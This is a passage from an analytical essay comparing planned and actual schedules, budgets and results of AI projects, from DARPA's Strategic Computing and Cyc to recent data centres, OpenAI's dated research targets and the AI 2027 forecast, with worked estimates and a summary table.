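The United States responded with its own programme. In June 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum told a Congressional committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable". Four months later DARPA published its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983).

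Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes the three applications DARPA used to steer the work: a robotic vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help naval commanders plan. Many of the technical targets came from what these applications would need. For example, the software was to understand speech in real time, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office or 500 words in a noisy place.

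The government approved $50 million for the first year of the Strategic Computing Program and spent just over $1 billion on it from 1983 to 1993, according to *What is DARPA's Strategic Computing Program?* (2019). Spending more than $500 million, ten times the first-year figure, does not show an overrun, because a first-year budget is not an estimate of the whole. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the programme as a ten-year, billion-dollar initiative, and by that description it cost about as much as intended.

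The vehicle and the pilot's assistant did not succeed as integrated systems, and for decades afterwards researchers mostly worked on vision, speech, planning and the other parts separately. DARPA commissioned a history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). A review of that book, *ARPA and SCI*, calls the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals may have been premature.

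DARPA's design made the goals harder to reach. It tried to advance chips, parallel computers, and software for vision, speech and reasoning together, and then to combine them. If an application needs four such components and each has a 70 per cent chance of being ready, the chance that all four are ready is only 24 per cent:

0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

The 70 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that the components are independent. But it shows how a programme can do well on most of its parts and still fail to deliver a finished vehicle. An estimate based on the cost of the parts would not show this risk.

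### Cyc

Cyc is the closest to a proper test of such estimates, because its planners published numerical estimates and the project continued for forty years. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Texas. He blamed the failures of earlier AI programs on their lack of common sense, and proposed to write common sense down by hand.

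Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, planned to encode a one-volume encyclopedia, together with everything that its writers assumed readers already knew. They had started with the article on coke, the fuel. It has three sentences, but to represent them the team had to record that fuels store energy, that processes start and stop, and that nobody makes a product worth less than its ingredients. They estimated the bulk of the work like this:

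30,000 articles × 1 paragraph each = 30,000 paragraphs

30,000 paragraphs ÷ 1 paragraph per person per day = 30,000 working days

30,000 working days ÷ 200 days a year = 150 person-years

The 200 days a year is implied by their total. They called the daily rate conservative, and they gave themselves roughly a decade.

The estimate depended on the work getting easier. In autumn 1985, an average article needed dozens of new common-sense entries. Lenat and colleagues guessed that this would fall to about 0.1 per article after the first few thousand, because most articles would resemble one already in the system. At that rate, the full encyclopedia would add about 3,000 entries, compared with 720,000 if every article needed two dozen. They had also found about 400 types of article, and reasoned that once the system had one of each type, lightly trained staff could produce the rest by copying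 and editing those.

Lenat and colleagues wrote down what they would do if they missed their targets. If they couldn't represent one article of each type within a few years, they would rethink the entire project. If they weren't close to finishing the encyclopedia after about ten years, they would do some "serious replanning".

A year later Lenat gave a much larger estimate, in rules instead of articles:

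| | Lenat's estimate in 1986 | Reported later |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | At least 250,000, probably twice that | About 24 million by 2017 |
| Person-years | At least 1,000, probably twice that | About 2,000 |
| Rules per person-year | 250 | 12,000 |

Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus confirmed the figure of 2,000 person-years in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). They describe a team of about 50 people working for four decades.

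So the upper estimate of labour was almost exactly right, but the estimate of the number of rules was off by a factor of about 50. The staff were far more productive than Lenat had predicted, partly because software helped them generalise each rule and spot contradictions. They averaged one rule every ten minutes, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours. The later count includes simple assertions as well as rules, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

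None of this got Cyc to its goal. Lenat expected that once the system knew enough, it would learn the rest by reading, a stage he compared to priming a pump. Liu, in *Cyc*, a critical history based on archives, traces how the estimate of "enough" changed:

- Around 1990 the team said that it had entered a million assertions, or 0.1 per cent of common sense, and would need 10 to 50 per cent. That means 100 million to 500 million assertions, and the deadline was 1995.
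- In 1991 a magazine gave Lenat's break-even point as about 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995.

The team had also measured the time needed to write and test a rule, which was about 80 minutes. At that rate, 10 million assertions would take 6,700 person-years and 100 million would take 67,000. To finish by 1995, the system would have had to do most of the reading itself before reaching the level that was supposed to let it read.

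Lenat tried to check the size of the job. He and others estimated how many concepts an adult has, and several methods gave a total near a million. Alan Kay multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each. Marvin Minsky multiplied the 200,000 hours a person spends awake before the age of 21 by four new concepts an hour. None of these methods estimated how much a machine must hold before it can learn on its own, which was what Lenat needed to know for the project.

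Cyc passed 10 million assertions long ago. Liu dates the completion of its initial knowledge base to about 2016, some 20 years late, and found no sign in 2025 that general intelligence had followed. He puts the cost at $200 million, or about $100,000 per person-year, and thinks Cyc's commercial customers could have bought much the same services from Oracle or IBM. Cyc never competed on public benchmarks, so a more favourable judgement is hard to support.

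More staff would not have helped, by the company's own account. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* reports that Cycorp, the firm that took over the project, experimented with larger teams and generally found that total productivity fell. It attributes the fall to a loss of coherence and longer reporting chains. Brooks's law describes a similar effect, in which adding people to a late software project makes it later. The paper gives no figures for Cycorp's experiments, but they suggest that adding people could not have shortened some of the project's four decades.

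### Data centres

It is much clearer when a data centre is finished, and at least one builder has beaten his own forecast. In May 2024 The Information reported that Elon Musk had told investors he wanted xAI's planned supercomputer running by autumn 2025. Musk announced in September 2024 that the supercomputer, Colossus, was online, about a year ahead of that target. Construction had taken just over four months.

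xAI saved time by skipping some of the slowest steps. It put the machines in an existing factory in Memphis and ran gas turbines on the site instead of waiting for a full connection to the grid. A developer without a suitable empty building, or whose neighbours and regulators object to turbines, can't count on the same schedule.

The Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, is a more ordinary case. Its builder, Crusoe, started work on the first two of eight buildings in June 2024. In March 2025 it said that they would have power in the first half of that year, and at the end of September it announced that they were live. They may have been late, but a building can have power for months before customers run anything in it. The forecast was also easy, because the deadline was only three months away. Schedules that developers publish before they have land, power and chips would be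 a better test, but those projects can be abandoned without an announcement, and then nobody records how late they were.

### OpenAI's dated targets

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

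Most of the projects above missed their dates, so one that met its date deserves attention. But an intern has no fixed level of skill, and OpenAI chose the definition, ran the measurements and announced the result. The definition includes the words "under human direction", so it is compatible with the frequent human interventions in the agents' longer tasks. Those interventions would be hard to reconcile with a definition that required the system to finish such tasks unaided.

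The 2028 target is still open. A rough idea of the distance comes from extending METR's trend for 18 months, starting from tasks of three working days, or 24 hours:

Doubling every 4 months: 24 × 2^(18 ÷ 4) ≈ 540 hours, or 14 weeks

Doubling every 7 months: 24 × 2^(18 ÷ 7) ≈ 140 hours, or 3.6 weeks

On the faster trend, by March 2028 agents would be doing tasks about as long as an average language-model research project, which Newman's reader put at three or four months. They still might not be able to complete such a project, because the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed through poor judgement, not lack of time. A researcher would also have to choose the questions, not just answer them as an intern does, and OpenAI would again decide whether its own system qualifies.

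### AI 2027 under its own marking

AI 2027, published in April 2025, made predictions specific enough to check. For example, its forecasters expected coding agents to score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems. The best released models scored about 75 per cent that August.

The forecasters later compared the progress of 2025 with the numbers in their scenario. They concluded that AI had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and afterwards revised this to "more like 75%". If the ratio stayed constant, an event that they had placed in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen much later:

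32 months ÷ 0.65 ≈ 49 months, or May 2029

32 months ÷ 0.75 ≈ 43 months, or November 2028

Being off by a third on the first year's pace is a respectable result for a forecast that many readers dismissed as science fiction. But the forecasters graded their own work, and a single percentage depends on which measures they included and how they weighted them. Benchmark scores are also easier to grade than the claims that matter most. Recent trends looked less impressive in Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal tasks than they do on public tests.

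A larger problem is that accurate predictions for 2025 are weak evidence that the scenario will be right about 2027. Its most distinctive predictions are about the later period, when AI systems do most of the research and progress speeds up sharply. The calculation assumes a constant ratio, so it leaves out this change. If the speed-up happens, a slow start will delay everything that follows but matter less in the end. Otherwise, the later dates will slip by much more than the calculation suggests.

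### How much weight the cases can bear

These cases can't supply a correction factor, because there are too few of them and they are far from a random sample. Even if all four of the older projects count as failures and had been drawn at random, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from 40 to 100 per cent. People remember Dartmouth because it named a field and Cyc because it went on for forty years, while nobody writes the history of an AI project that finished quietly on budget.

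The goals of these projects also shifted. Japan's planners and critics still disagree about what the Fifth Generation was for, and Lenat's estimates of how many assertions a machine would need before it could teach itself ranged from 10 million to 500 million within about two years. A forecaster who picks the goal after seeing the result can count almost any of these projects as a success or a failure.

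Early planners expected too much from a given staff, but some recent forecasters expected too little. In Newman's slower case, the time horizon would have grown from two hours in late 2025 to 16 hours in the second half of 2027, yet Claude Mythos Preview had reached the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks by May 2026. Part of the error arose because the two-hour figure was already somewhat out of date when he wrote, and his faster case assumed a doubling every four months. Musk's estimate for Colossus was also too slow. The forecast of a billion-dollar training run by 2027 looks about right.

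In the older cases, the staff, years and money were often close to the plan, at least once Lenat had revised his. The planners' recurring mistake was to assume that a job of that size would produce the result they wanted. For a data centre, finishing the job and getting the result are nearly the same thing, since the result is a building full of working chips. For research, a forecaster needs one estimate of the effort and another of the chance that it succeeds. A $1 billion programme with a one-in-four chance of success costs $4 billion per success on average, assuming the sponsor can pay for several independent attempts.

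| Project | Original estimate | What happened | Cost overrun | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth | 10 people, 2 months, a "significant advance" | A workshop with changing attendance, and a name for the field | None known | Nobody knew the size of the job |
| Fifth Generation | About 10 years | Working parallel machines that few people wanted, for ¥54.15 billion | None known | Ordinary processors improved, and the new machines were hard to program |
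| Strategic Computing | 10 years, about $1 billion | Mixed results, with no successful integrated vehicle or pilot's assistant | Little or none | Too many unready parts had to work together |
| Cyc | 150 person-years of data entry in 1985; at least 1,000 in all in 1986, probably 2,000 | 2,000 person-years over 40 years, without general intelligence | None against the upper estimate of effort | Writing the rules did not produce a machine that learns by itself |
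| Colossus | Running by autumn 2025 | Online by September 2024 | Not known | Existing building and on-site power |
| Abilene, first two buildings | Power in the first half of 2025 | Live by the end of September 2025 | Not known | Possibly none, since the milestones differ |
| OpenAI's research intern | September 2026 | Declared met that month, by OpenAI's own measures | Not known | None by OpenAI's definition |
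| OpenAI's automated researcher | March 2028 | Still open | – | – |
| AI 2027, progress in 2025 | The scenario's pace | About 65 per cent of it, later "more like 75%", by the forecasters' own grading | Not applicable | Measured progress was slower than predicted |
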